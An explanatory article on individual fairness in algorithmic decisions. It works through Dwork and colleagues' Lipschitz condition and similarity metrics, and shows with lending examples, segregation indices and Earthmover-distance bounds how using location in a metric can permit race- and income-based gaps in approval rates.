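# Individual fairness and the problem of defining similarity when location reveals race or income

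## Treating like cases alike, and why an address reveals race and income

Individual fairness is the requirement that people who are similar with respect to a decision receive similar treatment. The decision might concern a mortgage, an insurance premium or a university place. The idea is very old, but Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into a mathematical constraint that a computer can check. They left others to supply the similarity metric, a function that gives the distance between any two people for a particular decision, with 0 meaning no relevant difference. They expected that a regulator would usually impose the metric, or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they considered obtaining a justified metric one of the hardest problems in their framework.

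Whoever builds the similarity metric has to decide which facts about a person to include, and address is an especially awkward one. A house's location affects how much a lender could recover by selling it, so an address bears on the risk of a mortgage. In the United States and elsewhere, an address is also a good clue to the occupant's race and income.

### The principle and its missing part

The principle that like cases should be treated alike goes back at least to Book V of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. He describes a just distribution as a proportion between two people and their shares. If *a* and *b* stand for the people's claims and *c* and *d* for their shares, justice requires a/b = c/d. Someone with twice the claim gets twice the share, and people with equal claims get equal shares. He observes that quarrels break out when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal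 ones.

Aristotle then observes that everyone agrees shares should follow merit of some kind, but they disagree about how to measure it. Democratic states measure merit by free birth, oligarchies by wealth, others by noble birth, and a true aristocracy by virtue. Every city therefore uses the same equation with different inputs.

A loan shows how much hangs on this. Suppose two people each apply for a $200,000 mortgage. Each earns $60,000 and has repaid every past debt on time. One is buying in a district where prices have held steady, the other in a district where they have been falling. A lender who compares borrowers by their records finds two like cases and owes them the same interest rate. A lender who compares the security behind the loans finds two unlike cases, and may charge the second buyer more. Both lenders can truthfully claim to treat like cases alike! Anyone who objects to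 one of them has to object to the choice of what to compare. (Philosophers disagree about whether a principle that leaves so much open has any content of its own.)

### Protected traits, proxies and two kinds of fairness

Most people would want to keep race out of the comparison. Race is a protected trait, meaning a characteristic that should not count against a person under law or ethics. US federal statutes on housing, credit and employment cover race and national origin, among other traits. They do not cover low income itself, though several states forbid landlords to reject tenants because of the source of their income, such as a housing voucher.

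A proxy is a feature that is not itself a protected trait but carries information about one. Dwork and colleagues call it "redundant encoding" when the rest of a person's data is, in practice, enough to infer the trait. Their example is an informal study in which two researchers used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends on Facebook to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting that field from his own profile would have hidden very little. Location is an unusually broad proxy. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, single it out because it often correlates with several protected traits at once, such as race and national origin, while lenders and insurers tend to treat it as a neutral technical input.

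One way to check a lender for discrimination is to test for statistical parity, which requires that two groups receive each outcome at the same rate. If the lender approves half of its white applicants, it must also approve half of its Black applicants. A lender can meet this condition and still treat particular people badly. Suppose it approves the strongest half of the white applicants and the weakest half of the Black applicants, perhaps in order to show later that Black borrowers default. Dwork and colleagues include this tactic in a "catalogue of evils" at the end of their paper. The approval rates are equal, but a Black applicant with an excellent record who was rejected in favor of someone with a poor one still has a complaint, and comparing the rates would not reveal it.

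Individual fairness starts from one person's complaint and compares her with people who resemble her. It does not guarantee equal rates across groups, because two groups may differ in the traits the similarity metric measures. How much they differ in location depends partly on history.

### How American neighbourhoods came to differ by race and income

In the 1910s, some American cities passed zoning ordinances that assigned blocks by race. The Supreme Court struck down Louisville's in *Buchanan v. Warley* in 1917, but many local governments ignored the ruling or worked around it, according to a history by the housing nonprofit Enterprise Community Partners. Some encouraged restrictive covenants, clauses that barred selling or renting a property to non-white households. Others turned to exclusionary zoning, which *The Metamorphoses of Racial Discrimination in American Real Estate* (2024)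 describes as often a kind of economic regulation, such as allowing only single-family houses or setting minimum lot sizes and floor areas. These rules didn't mention race, but they raised the minimum price of living in an area, which was often enough to keep non-white households out.

Lenders did the same through credit. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* defines redlining as denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify. In the example of the two mortgage applicants, a redlining lender lets the district override everything else. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) made this national policy from 1934. The agency insured private mortgages against default, and its staff concluded that no loan could be sound in a neighbourhood where Black people lived or might later live. Its 1938 manual warned underwriters about "infiltration of inharmonious racial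 groups" and recommended covenants to prevent it.

A team of geographers, sociologists and historians digitised more than 100,000 paper loan files from 38 states and published the first national count in *Nature* in 2026. UC Santa Barbara's *Exclusionary federal mortgage lending widened racial wealth gap in the US* reports that Black Americans made up 10% of the population and 10% of veterans, but received 2% of FHA loans between 1935 and 1947 and 5% of the loans that the Veterans Administration backed. Immigrants received loans roughly in proportion to their numbers under both programmes, so a general suspicion of outsiders does not explain the gap.

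Scholars still argue about the colour-coded maps on which another New Deal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, graded city districts by credit risk. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, found that the FHA had kept out of the low-income neighbourhoods where most urban Black Americans lived from the time it began, so the maps explain less of that exclusion. NBER's *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods* (2021) summarises related research, which concluded that the maps locked in segregation that already existed. In contrast, Reaves, Newton and colleagues (2026), in *How the Federal Home Loan Bank Board Shared Home Owners Loan Corporation*, present evidence that officials shared the maps with private lenders and knew what the lenders would do with them. Both sides accept that lenders avoided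 Black neighbourhoods, but they disagree about which documents caused the harm.

Public housing had a similar effect. Bressler (2025), in *Building Segregation*, tracked over a million public housing units built between 1935 and 1973 and found that they caused large and lasting increases in the Black share of the surrounding neighbourhoods and substantial falls in median income. Meanwhile, white families were leaving for the suburbs. Carlson, Logan and Won, in *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020*, studied 219 metropolitan areas. Total Black-white segregation peaked around 1960 and has since dropped below its 1930 level, mostly because neighbourhoods within cities and within suburbs have become more mixed. Segregation between cities and suburbs, and between one suburb and another, has barely changed since 1960 and now accounts for nearly half of the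 total. Even a coarse location in a metric, such as the name of a town, can therefore carry information about race.

Congress outlawed racially motivated redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968, but the law did not redistribute the wealth that homeowners had already built up, and where people can buy a home depends on their wealth. DeSilver (2026), in *The Median Wealth of Black U.S. Households Has Fallen by a Quarter*, reports that median net worth in 2025 was $332,100 for white households and $36,800 for Black households. The ratio was nine to one, up from a little over six to one in 2022. A 20% deposit on a $250,000 house is $50,000, which is more than the median Black household's entire net worth. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), which covers the survey behind these wealth figures, reports that median family income rose 7% overall but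 fell for Black families.

House prices sort people by income, whatever their race. The Minneapolis Fed's *American neighborhoods are segregated by income* describes one mechanism. When a college degree starts to pay better, parents bid more for homes in the neighbourhoods that give children the best start. Builders cannot add houses there quickly, partly because of local regulations, so prices rise until only the richest can afford to live there. This sorting has not increased steadily, however. *Income Segregation*, a study that corrected census estimates for sampling bias, found that income segregation rose markedly in the 1980s but only selectively after 1990.

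Evidence suggests that this income pattern does not fully explain the racial one, so an address can add information about race to a metric that already counts income. The sociologist Sean Reardon and his co-authors found large and persistent racial differences in neighbourhood conditions among households with the same annual income. In a starker comparison, which Saxena and colleagues cite from ethnographic research, Black families earning at least $100,000 tend to live in neighbourhoods with the same disadvantages as those of the average white family earning $30,000 or less.

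Saxena and colleagues draw on US law and history but stress that the problem also exists in other countries. The work they cite includes a 2010 study by Emre Korsu and Sandrine Wenglenski of residential segregation, access to jobs and long-term unemployment in the Paris region.

### Measuring segregation, and guessing a person's group

The usual yardstick is the dissimilarity index, D. Divide a city into zones. For each zone, take the share of all the city's group A members who live there and the share of all its group B members who live there, and find the difference between the two shares, ignoring its sign. Add up the differences and halve the total:

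D = ½ Σᵢ | aᵢ/A − bᵢ/B |

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of each group in zone i, and A and B are the groups' citywide totals. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Measures of Residential Segregation* gives the index a range from 0 (complete integration) to 1 (complete segregation) and interprets it as the share of a group that would have to move for every neighbourhood to match the city's overall mix. Many publications multiply the index by 100, and on that scale the *Resource Sheet Residential Segregation Measures* (2026) treats anything over 60 as high.

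A small invented population makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It has two districts, South and North, and 200 people. Of the 100 people in group A, 80 live in South and 20 in North. Of the 100 in group B, 20 live in South and 80 in North. The shares differ by 0.6 in each district, so

D = ½ (|0.80 − 0.20| + |0.20 − 0.80|) = 0.60

If only members of group A moved, 60 of the 100 would have to go from South to North for each district to be half A and half B.

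Real cities fall on both sides of this figure. *Metropolitan Segregation* (Logan and Stults, 2021) reports an average Black-white D of 0.55 across US metropolitan areas in the 2020 census, the most recent, down from a peak of 0.79 in the 1960s and 1970s. The typical Black resident lived in a neighbourhood that was 41% Black and 34% white, and the typical white resident in one that was 69% white and 9% Black. These figures are based on census tracts, areas of roughly 3,000 to 5,000 people. The two-district population is about as segregated as metropolitan New Orleans.

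Suppose someone has to guess a person's group knowing only which district they live in. A sensible guesser would say A for South and B for North, and would be right about 80 of the As and 80 of the Bs, or 160 of the 200 people (80%). Without knowing the district, the guesser could expect to be right only half the time.

In general, when the two groups are equal in size, the best guess from the zone alone is right (1 + D)/2 of the time, however many zones there are. The last column of the table applies that formula to four metropolitan areas, assuming the guesser faces equal numbers of Black and white residents.

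| Metropolitan area | Black-white D, 2020 (Logan and Stults) | Correct guesses from the census tract alone |
|---|---|---|
| Newark | 0.766 | 88% |
| Chicago | 0.738 | 87% |
| New Orleans | 0.602 | 80% |
| Las Vegas | 0.374 | 69% |

A full address gives a more precise location than a tract, and splitting zones into smaller ones can raise D but never lower it. So these percentages are, if anything, too low for someone who has the address and figures for smaller areas.

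When groups differ in size, an address can be informative without improving the guesser's score. Suppose group A had 900 members instead of 100, with the same 80/20 split between the districts. D would still be 0.60, but North would hold 180 As and 80 Bs, so the best guess would be A in both districts, with or without the address. Yet a resident of North would have a 31% chance of belonging to group B, compared with less than 3% for a resident of South.

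This matters even if a lender never guesses anyone's group. Suppose it deletes the race column from its files, a policy Dwork and colleagues call "fairness through blindness", and then refuses every applicant from North because house prices there are falling. It turns away 80% of group B and 20% of group A, just as it would have with the column in place. These percentages are the same whether group A has 100 members or 900.

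## The rule Dwork and her co-authors wrote down

A lender that refuses everyone from North without looking at race is hard to catch by inspecting its files. Dwork and her colleagues wanted a rule that would constrain such a lender without anyone having to trust it. Their motivating example came from a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* article about the credit card company Capital One. When someone visited its website, a tracking company called x+1 used her browsing history, location and shopping habits to place her in one of 66 groups. One group, "White Picket Fences", was made up of people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income just above $50,000. Capital One used a visitor's group to choose which cards to show her first. This risked steering, the illegal practice of guiding minorities towards worse credit offers.

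Their solution limits how differently a decision-maker may treat any two people. The limit for each pair is the distance between them under the similarity metric.

### People, outcomes and probabilities

The formal version starts with a set of people and a set of possible outcomes, such as "approve" and "reject". A classifier, M, gives each person x a probability of each outcome, written M(x). One applicant might have a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of rejection, and the lender then draws the outcome at those odds. The rule is

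D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

The right side of the inequality is the similarity metric, and D on the left measures how far apart the two people's probabilities are. Mathematicians call this kind of limit a Lipschitz condition. If two people are at distance 0.1, their treatment can differ by at most 0.1, and if they are at distance 0, the lender must give them the same chances.

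The metric has to meet few requirements. A distance can't be negative, it must be the same in both directions, and everyone is at distance 0 from herself. But two people's distances to a third person also limit how differently the two can be treated. Suppose x is 0.1 from y, and y is 0.1 from z. Then the treatment of x and z can differ by at most 0.2, even if a regulator has set the distance between them at 0.9.

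For D, Dwork and colleagues first consider the statistical distance. For each outcome a, take the difference between the two people's probabilities, ignoring its sign, then add up the differences and halve the total:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ | P(a) − Q(a) |

(This is the same arithmetic as the dissimilarity index, with outcomes in place of zones.) With only two outcomes it becomes very simple. If x has probability p of approval and y has probability q, then

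½ ( |p − q| + |(1 − p) − (1 − q)| ) = |p − q|

so the statistical distance is just the difference between their chances of approval.

With more outcomes, the formula does not account for how good or bad each one is. Suppose one applicant has a 50% chance of a cheap loan, a 30% chance of an expensive loan and a 20% chance of rejection. A second applicant's chances are 40%, 40% and 20%, and a third's are 40%, 30% and 30%. The second and third are both at statistical distance 0.1 from the first, although the third is ten percentage points more likely to be rejected and the second is only more likely to be charged a higher interest rate.

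The paper also offers an alternative based on ratios. For each outcome, the larger probability is divided by the smaller, and the distance is the logarithm of the largest ratio. If one person has a 1% chance of a loan and another has 2%, their statistical distance is 0.01, but their ratio distance is log 2, about 0.69. This version connects the rule to differential privacy, a technique Dwork had helped to invent for protecting people whose records are in a database. Instead of two people, differential privacy compares two databases that differ by a single record. The probability of any given answer to a query must be nearly the same for both, so the answer reveals very little about the person whose record differs.

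### Why a fixed cut-off breaks the rule

Suppose Ana and Ben apply for mortgages and the metric puts them at distance 0.1. Ana's credit score is slightly higher, and the lender wants to approve her and reject him. If it uses a cut-off between their scores, her chance of approval is 1 and his is 0, but the rule allows their chances to differ by at most 0.1.

The lender can comply by using probabilities. If it has money for only one loan, it can hold a lottery that gives Ana a 55% chance and Ben a 45% chance. Her advantage is then in proportion to the difference between them. A fixed cut-off complies only if everyone just above it is at distance 1 from everyone just below it, which is unlikely when applicants' scores vary continuously.

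In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) proved a general version of this for cases where people can work to raise their scores. Even if the rule allowed a gap of a thousand times the distance, some pair near a fixed cut-off would still break it. They propose drawing the cut-off at random from a range of values. If a lender draws it from between 600 and 700, with every value equally likely, each extra point of credit score in that range adds one percentage point to an applicant's chance of approval.

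They tested this on 5,000 simulated borrowers, generated from real distributions of credit scores among Black and white Americans. For each policy they found the worst pair, meaning the two people whose difference in treatment was largest relative to the distance between them. That ratio fell from 4.421 under the best fixed cut-off to 0.100 under the most restrictive random one, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.986 to 0.975. F1 fell much more, from 0.680 to 0.545, on records of 18,692 law students, where the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam. Smoothing out the cut-off helped simulated borrowers who were close to it but did nothing for the racial group with lower scores, and the gap between the two groups' approval rates stayed at 35.5 percentage points.

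Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) point out in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that a lottery may also give the same person different results on different tries, which seems unfair in itself and encourages people to keep trying. If Ben has a 45% chance of approval each time he applies, he has an 83% chance of at least one approval in three applications.

One way around this is to draw a single random number between 0 and 1, use it for every applicant, and approve everyone whose probability is at least that high. With probabilities of 55% and 45%, Ana and Ben are both approved 45% of the time and both rejected 45% of the time. They get different decisions only 10% of the time, which matches the distance between them. With a separate draw for each applicant, they would get different decisions 50.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues proved that no method preserves fairness better than using a single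 number, but it makes the lender's totals erratic. If every applicant's probability is near 50%, the lender approves almost everyone or almost no one. Wu and colleagues also devised a compromise that keeps the totals steadier but is less fair.

But once the lender has drawn its number, it is again using a fixed cut-off. If the number is 0.5, the lender approves Ana and rejects Ben. The Lipschitz condition applies only to their chances before the draw, which may not satisfy Ben.

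### Finding the best policy the rule allows

Many classifiers satisfy the condition for any given metric, so the decision-maker still has a choice. Dwork and colleagues let it state its preferences as a loss function, L(x, a), which gives the cost of assigning outcome a to person x. Writing μₓ(a) for the probability that x receives outcome a, the task is to

minimise the average over all people x of Σₐ μₓ(a) · L(x, a)

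subject to

- D(μₓ, μᵧ) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair x, y
- μₓ(a) ≥ 0 and Σₐ μₓ(a) = 1 for every x

The second line of constraints only ensures that the numbers are probabilities. With either of the two outcome distances, the problem is a linear program, meaning that its goal and constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns, and standard software can solve it. The absolute values in the statistical distance can be rewritten as linear constraints. For example, |p − q| ≤ 0.1 is the same as p − q ≤ 0.1 and q − p ≤ 0.1. Procaccia and de Raaij's Harvard lecture notes, *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), show how to handle more than two outcomes by adding a helper variable for each outcome and pair.

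The solutions can be surprising. Suppose the lender expects to earn $1,000 from a loan to Ana and to lose $500 on a loan to Ben, and has enough money for both. Without the rule it would approve only Ana and make $1,000. Under the rule its best policy is to approve Ana for certain and give Ben a 90% chance, for an expected profit of $550. Now suppose it expects to lose $3,000 on Ben instead. Its best policy is then to reject Ben and give Ana a 10% chance, for an expected profit of $100. Nothing about Ana has changed! She has lost a near-certain mortgage because the metric places her close to someone the lender wants to avoid. (The 55/45 lottery was the result of a limit of one loan, which the original program does not include. A lender or a university with a fixed number of places would have to add that constraint.)

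The program always has a solution, because treating everyone the same satisfies every possible metric. If all applicants have identical chances, the left side of the condition is 0 for every pair, and 0 is never more than the distance. This policy is usually useless to a lender, since it ignores everything the lender knows about the applicants. It can also be cruel, because a bank can comply by rejecting everybody. *What's fair about individual fairness* raises a similar but broader objection, that a decision-maker can satisfy the condition while systematically making people worse off for no good reason.

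The condition also does not require better treatment for better applicants. A metric based on creditworthiness measures how far apart two people are, but not which of them should do better. Dwork and colleagues intend this, so that an advertiser who wants customers with good credit and one with a product for people with poor credit can use the same metric.

A more practical difficulty is the size of the linear program. A population of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and for a yes/no decision each pair needs two linear constraints. The 200 people in the two-district population make 19,900 pairs and 39,800 constraints. A lender with 100,000 applicants would have about five billion pairs. The original paper says only that the program's size is polynomial in the number of people and outcomes. Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, found that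 it scales poorly in practice, and that enforcing the condition on every pair moved the results far from the original model's predictions. They blamed the constraints between people who are not very similar, and dropped those constraints. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, relax the rule further and compare each person's prediction with a weighted average of their near neighbours' predictions. That makes it easier to identify who is being treated oddly, but differences within a neighbourhood can cancel out in the average.

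The program also covers only the people already in it, so a lender has to extend the policy to each new applicant. The paper describes this as an additional challenge.

### Three ways for equal rates to be unfair

Statistical parity is much easier to check, so Dwork and colleagues explain why they did not settle for it. They describe three cases in which two groups receive an outcome at equal rates but individuals have good reason to complain.

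In the first example, talented students from a minority tend to go into science and engineering, while those from the majority go into finance. An organisation that wants the most talented people but knows nothing about the minority's culture recruits from economics courses. It may take equal proportions of both groups and still pick the wrong members of the minority. The organisation intends no harm, and it loses out too. In Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016), Dwork explains that this example gave the paper its title. A good metric would place a minority student of mathematics close to a majority student of finance, and building one takes awareness of both cultures.

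In the second case, a lender deliberately approves weak Black applicants, a tactic the paper calls a self-fulfilling prophecy. In a milder form, some firms that are hiring interview enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors who will count them, but take less care to invite the best ones. The same thing can happen without malice if a firm selects carefully from one group and at random from the other.

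The third case, subset targeting, is possible because parity for a group does not guarantee parity within it. An advertiser shows a product to equal shares of a minority and of everyone else, but it picks minority members who are likely to be interested and other people who almost certainly aren't. Nearly everyone who clicks on the advertisement then belongs to the minority. The paper also gives the example of an advertiser that must show its advertisement to people with HIV at the same rate as to everyone else. It can comply and still target people who have AIDS by choosing mostly them from the HIV-positive group.

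The Lipschitz condition can prevent all of these if the metric measures the right things. A strong minority applicant who is close to a strong majority applicant under the metric must have nearly the same chance of approval, so a lender can't approve the majority applicant while passing her over for a weak minority applicant.

### The practices the rule should stop

An appendix to the paper lists six practices the authors want to prevent. The most direct is explicit discrimination, where a decision-maker checks whether someone belongs to a protected group and treats her worse if she does.

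Discrimination by redundant encoding replaces that check with a practically equivalent one. The example of Facebook friends involved one deliberate prediction, but Dwork and colleagues were more worried about advertisers who hold months or years of a person's online activity. The whole record may reveal membership of a group even when no single item does. A model that learns to avoid certain browsing histories can harm a minority even if nobody knows the encoding exists and its designers never thought about that minority.

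Redlining is their best-known case of redundant encoding. They use the *Encyclopedia of Chicago*'s definition, which the Chicago History Museum also uses: arbitrarily denying or limiting financial services in particular neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are people of colour or poor. The definition covers income as well as race. The word "arbitrarily" leaves room for a lender to reply that it has a reason, such as falling house prices.

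The fourth practice generalises redlining. A business cuts off a segment of the population in which a protected group is over-represented, even if the group is not a majority there. In the larger version of the two-district population, with 900 people in group A, group B is a minority in North, at 31%, but makes up just 10% of the whole population, so a lender that abandons North is engaging in this practice.

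The fifth item on the list is the self-fulfilling prophecy, and the last is reverse tokenism, a way for a bank to defend itself against a charge of discrimination. When a rejected minority applicant complains, the bank points to a better-qualified majority applicant whom it also rejected. If it turned him down just to have this answer ready, it has given up one good customer to refute every complaint. The Lipschitz condition makes this difficult because the token applicant is close to other strong applicants, so the bank can't reject him with certainty while approving them with certainty.

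A decision-maker might still try to satisfy the condition first and discriminate afterwards. In the advertising example, Dwork and colleagues therefore have people classified by x+1, which holds the data, rather than by Capital One. They show that if the assignment to groups satisfies the condition, any decision Capital One bases on the group alone also satisfies it. This protection depends on Capital One learning nothing else about the visitor, whereas a mortgage lender also has the applicant's address from the application form.

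### Where the metric is supposed to come from

All of this takes the metric as given. Dwork and colleagues say it should ideally capture the truth about how similar people are for the task. Where nobody knows the truth, it should be the best approximation society can agree on. That is one reason they want an outside body to supply the metric, and want it to be public and open to continual revision. Publishing it would also help outsiders check a classifier, because an auditor can apply the metric to data the classifier never saw.

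The metric has to be specific to the task, because two people may be similar as heart patients and very different as borrowers. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Dwork says it makes sense to distinguish between groups when advertising hair products, but that doing so for financial products is illegal.

Dwork and her co-authors argue that metrics of a sort are already common. Lenders use credit scores, and some colleges combine grades with test results. Moritz Hardt, one of the co-authors, notes in slides for a talk that insurers and financial firms use risk metrics widely but keep them secret. A credit score ranks people by quality on a single scale, but a metric that draws on several traits need not rank them. The most promising example the co-authors found was AALIM, a project to help cardiologists find patients with similar heart scans, heart sounds and medical reports and see how colleagues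 had treated them. AALIM did not yet produce the distances their rule needs.

They also accept that someone might adjust a metric deliberately. Some college admissions offices, for example, add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups. The mathematics works with any metric, so no one can use it to judge whether the original metric or an adjustment to it is justified.

Five years after the paper, Dwork told Quanta Magazine that justifying a metric was a much harder problem than privacy, that she doubted people could agree on who should be treated like whom, and that she had no idea how to get a good answer from machine learning. An admissions officer might find two applicants equally desirable for completely different reasons, and the metric has to turn that judgment into a number. She expected early attempts to be wrong and called for "sunshine", by which she meant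 publishing the metric and letting people argue about it. Khoury College of Computer Sciences' *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern* reports that she also said a metric would have to come from a system that is already fair, and that there may not be one.

Later researchers have developed ways to learn metrics from people's judgments, but Zhao and Ng still call it a recurring challenge that the principle can't be used until someone specifies a meaningful way to compare people. Procaccia and de Raaij observe that it is unclear even which features the comparison should include, since the law restricts some and others raise ethical concerns.

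### The condition behind the promise to stop redlining

Location is one of those features, and whether the rule prevents redlining depends on how the metric handles it. Dwork and her co-authors write only that the metric "can eliminate" redundant encodings of certain attributes, and so prevent redlining based on them. It does this only if it doesn't count people as less similar because they live in different neighbourhoods.

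If all 200 people in the two-district population have the same income and the same record of repaying debts, a metric that ignores location puts everyone at distance 0 from everyone else. A lender that rejects applicants from North must then reject applicants from South as well, so it can't redline.

But house prices are falling in North, which is a reason to include them in a metric meant to measure mortgage risk accurately. If the regulator agrees and sets the distance between any resident of North and any resident of South at 1, the rule allows the lender to approve everyone in South and reject everyone in North.

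Later in their paper, in discussing affirmative action, Dwork and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the condition may fail to prevent some of the practices they list if two groups are far apart under the metric. In their example, a protected group makes up a tenth of the population, and a metric related to credit scores places 90% of its members in a low-scoring cluster, along with an equal number of other people. A hostile lender could show that cluster an advertisement designed to drive customers away, losing nine-tenths of the protected group but only a tenth of everyone else. In the two-district population, the lender that shuts out North still turns away four times as many Bs as As, even though all 19,900 pairs satisfy the Lipschitz condition.

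## How the similarity metric decides how unequal outcomes may be

A lender that refuses everyone in North breaks the Lipschitz condition under one metric and satisfies it under another. Dwork and colleagues proved a theorem that also covers the cases in between. For a given metric and two groups, it gives the largest difference in average chance of approval that a classifier can produce while satisfying the condition. Before any lender makes a decision, a regulator can use the theorem to calculate how much inequality a metric permits.

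### Pairing people across groups

The theorem uses the Earthmover distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. The name comes from picturing each group as a pile of earth and measuring the work needed to reshape one pile into the other.

For two groups of 100, pair each A with a different B and look up the distance between them under the similarity metric. Then take the average over the 100 pairs. Some pairings give a lower average than others, and the lowest possible average is the Earthmover distance. If the groups differ in size, the calculation uses shares of each group instead of whole people:

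minimise Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the share of group A that moves from person x's position to person y's. The shares leaving each position must add up to group A's share at that position, and the shares arriving must add up to group B's.

According to Theorem 3.3 of the paper, if no distance is greater than 1, the largest possible gap equals the Earthmover distance. It is easy to prove that the gap can't be larger:

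1. Take any pairing. In each pair, the rule limits the difference between the A's chance of approval and the B's to the distance between them.
2. Add up these differences and divide by 100. Everyone appears in exactly one pair, so the result is the average chance in group A minus the average chance in group B. It can't exceed the average distance between partners.
3. This holds for every pairing, including the one with the lowest average, which is the Earthmover distance.

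Swapping the groups gives the same limit in the other direction.

Dwork and colleagues mention this argument only in a remark. Their main proof is longer, but it also shows that some classifier always reaches the limit. Finding the classifier with the largest gap is a linear program, and so is finding the pairing with the smallest average distance. They show that the two programs are duals, which guarantees that their optimal values are equal.

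This second half depends on the requirement that no distance exceeds 1. Suppose 90 of the 100 As are identical to all the Bs, and the other ten are at distance 5 from everyone else. The Earthmover distance between the groups is 0.5, but the gap in their approval rates can be at most 0.1, because two people's chances of approval can never differ by more than 1. A regulator can remove this mismatch by capping every distance at 1, which doesn't change what the rule allows.

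The limit also applies when there are more than two outcomes, such as several interest rates. If the lender uses the ratio version of the rule, which compares probabilities by dividing them, the gap still can't exceed the Earthmover distance. The largest possible gap may be smaller than that, and the paper leaves its exact size open.

### Three metrics for two districts

Suppose the lender gives every applicant in the two-district population a repayment score of either 0.4 or 0.8. In each district, half of each group has the low score and half has the high one. For example, 40 of the 80 As in South score 0.4 and the other 40 score 0.8.

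A regulator might count only the difference in scores. Two people with the same score are then at distance 0, and two people with different scores are at distance 0.4, wherever they live. Each group has 50 low scorers and 50 high scorers, so everyone in one group can be paired with someone in the other who has the same score. The Earthmover distance between the groups is therefore 0, so no classifier that obeys the rule can approve them at different rates. The lender can still favour better risks, for example by approving 45% of low scorers and 85% of high scorers, which comes to 65% of each group.

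Now suppose the regulator accepts that house prices are relevant and adds a location weight, w, of 0.5 to the distance between people in different districts. The best pairing matches 20 As in South with Bs in South and 20 As in North with Bs in North, all at distance 0. The remaining 60 As in South are paired with the remaining 60 Bs in North. The partners can still have the same score, but each pair is at distance 0.5. The Earthmover distance is therefore 60 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.30.

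A lender can reach this limit by ignoring the scores and approving 20% of applicants in South and 70% in North:

- group A: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%
- group B: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 60%

To avoid North instead, it can reverse the percentages and approve 60% of As and 30% of Bs. Or it can approve half of the applicants in South and nobody in North. It would then approve 40% of As and 10% of Bs. The gap is still 30 percentage points, but an A's chance is now four times a B's instead of twice. The theorem limits the difference between the two rates, not their ratio. The ratio version of the rule is stricter here. With the same metric, the most unequal policy it allows approves about 38% in one district and 62% in the other, so the gap between the groups is about 15 points.

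Leaving location out does not guarantee equal rates, however. Consider the earlier metric that counts only scores, but with 70% of As and 30% of Bs having the low score. In groups of 100, 30 low-scoring As can be paired with low-scoring Bs and 30 high-scoring As with high-scoring Bs, but the other 40 As have low scores and must be paired with high-scoring Bs. The Earthmover distance is 40 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.16.

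The lender reaches this limit with the natural policy of making each applicant's chance of approval equal to her score. It then approves 52% of group A and 68% of group B, even though it treats applicants with the same score identically.

The two sources of inequality can add up. In the last row of the table, scores differ between the groups and the metric also includes the location weight. (Each group's scores follow the same pattern in both districts.)

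| What the metric counts | Low scorers in A and B | Earthmover distance | A policy that reaches it | Approved in A | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50% and 50% | 0 | 45% of low scorers, 85% of high scorers | 65% | 65% |
| Score and district (w = 0.5) | 50% and 50% | 0.30 | 20% in South, 70% in North | 30% | 60% |
| Score | 70% and 30% | 0.16 | Chance equal to score | 52% | 68% |
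| Score and district (w = 0.5) | 70% and 30% | 0.46 | South: 0% of low scorers, 40% of high scorers; North: 50% and 90% | 22% | 68% |

### The location weight times the segregation index

The figure of 0.30 is the location weight, 0.5, multiplied by the population's dissimilarity index, 0.60. Dwork and colleagues do not give this formula, but it follows from their theorem for any number of zones. (D here means the dissimilarity index, not the distance between outcomes.)

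Suppose a metric adds w to the distance between any two people in different zones, and scores have the same distribution in both groups and in every zone. If a zone contains 8% of all As and 3% of all Bs, then 3% of each group can find partners there. In general, the share that can pair up within a zone is the smaller of the two groups' shares, which equals half their sum minus half their difference. Over all zones, the half-sums add up to 1 and the half-differences add up to D. So

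share with a partner in the same zone = 1 − D

The remaining share, D, must find partners in other zones, at a distance of at least w. Because scores have the same distribution everywhere, these partners can have identical scores, so nothing else adds to the distance. Provided no distance exceeds 1,

largest permitted gap = w × D

A lender can create a gap of w × D even if scores differ between groups or zones. It finds every zone where group B's share is larger than group A's and makes the chance of approval there higher by w than everywhere else. The rule permits this because people in different zones are always at least w apart. Differences in scores may permit a larger gap.

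The formula is intuitive because D is the share of a group that would have to move to even out the zones, and the Earthmover distance weights each of those moves by w.

Logan and Stults report a Black-white index of 0.751 for metropolitan Milwaukee in 2020. If a metric treats census tracts as zones and sets w at 0.5, a lender there could approve Black and white applicants at rates 38 percentage points apart. A weight of 0.1 would still allow a gap of 7.5 points, and keeping the gap below 5 points would require w below 0.067. In Las Vegas, which is about half as segregated, the same weights allow gaps about half as large. A single national weight would therefore protect people least in the most segregated cities.

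The permitted gap can also change while the metric stays the same. In FRED, the St. Louis Fed's economic database, the *White to Non-White Racial Dissimilarity (5-year estimate) Index for Caldwell Parish, LA* rose from 38.1% in 2023 to 47.8% in 2024. With w at 0.5, the largest permitted gap between white and non-white residents would have grown from 19 points to 24.

These calculations use figures for residents, but a lender makes decisions about applicants. If mortgage applicants are less segregated than the population as a whole, the permitted gap is smaller. To apply the same formula to income, a regulator can replace the racial index with one for poor and affluent households.

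### When the metric puts two groups far apart

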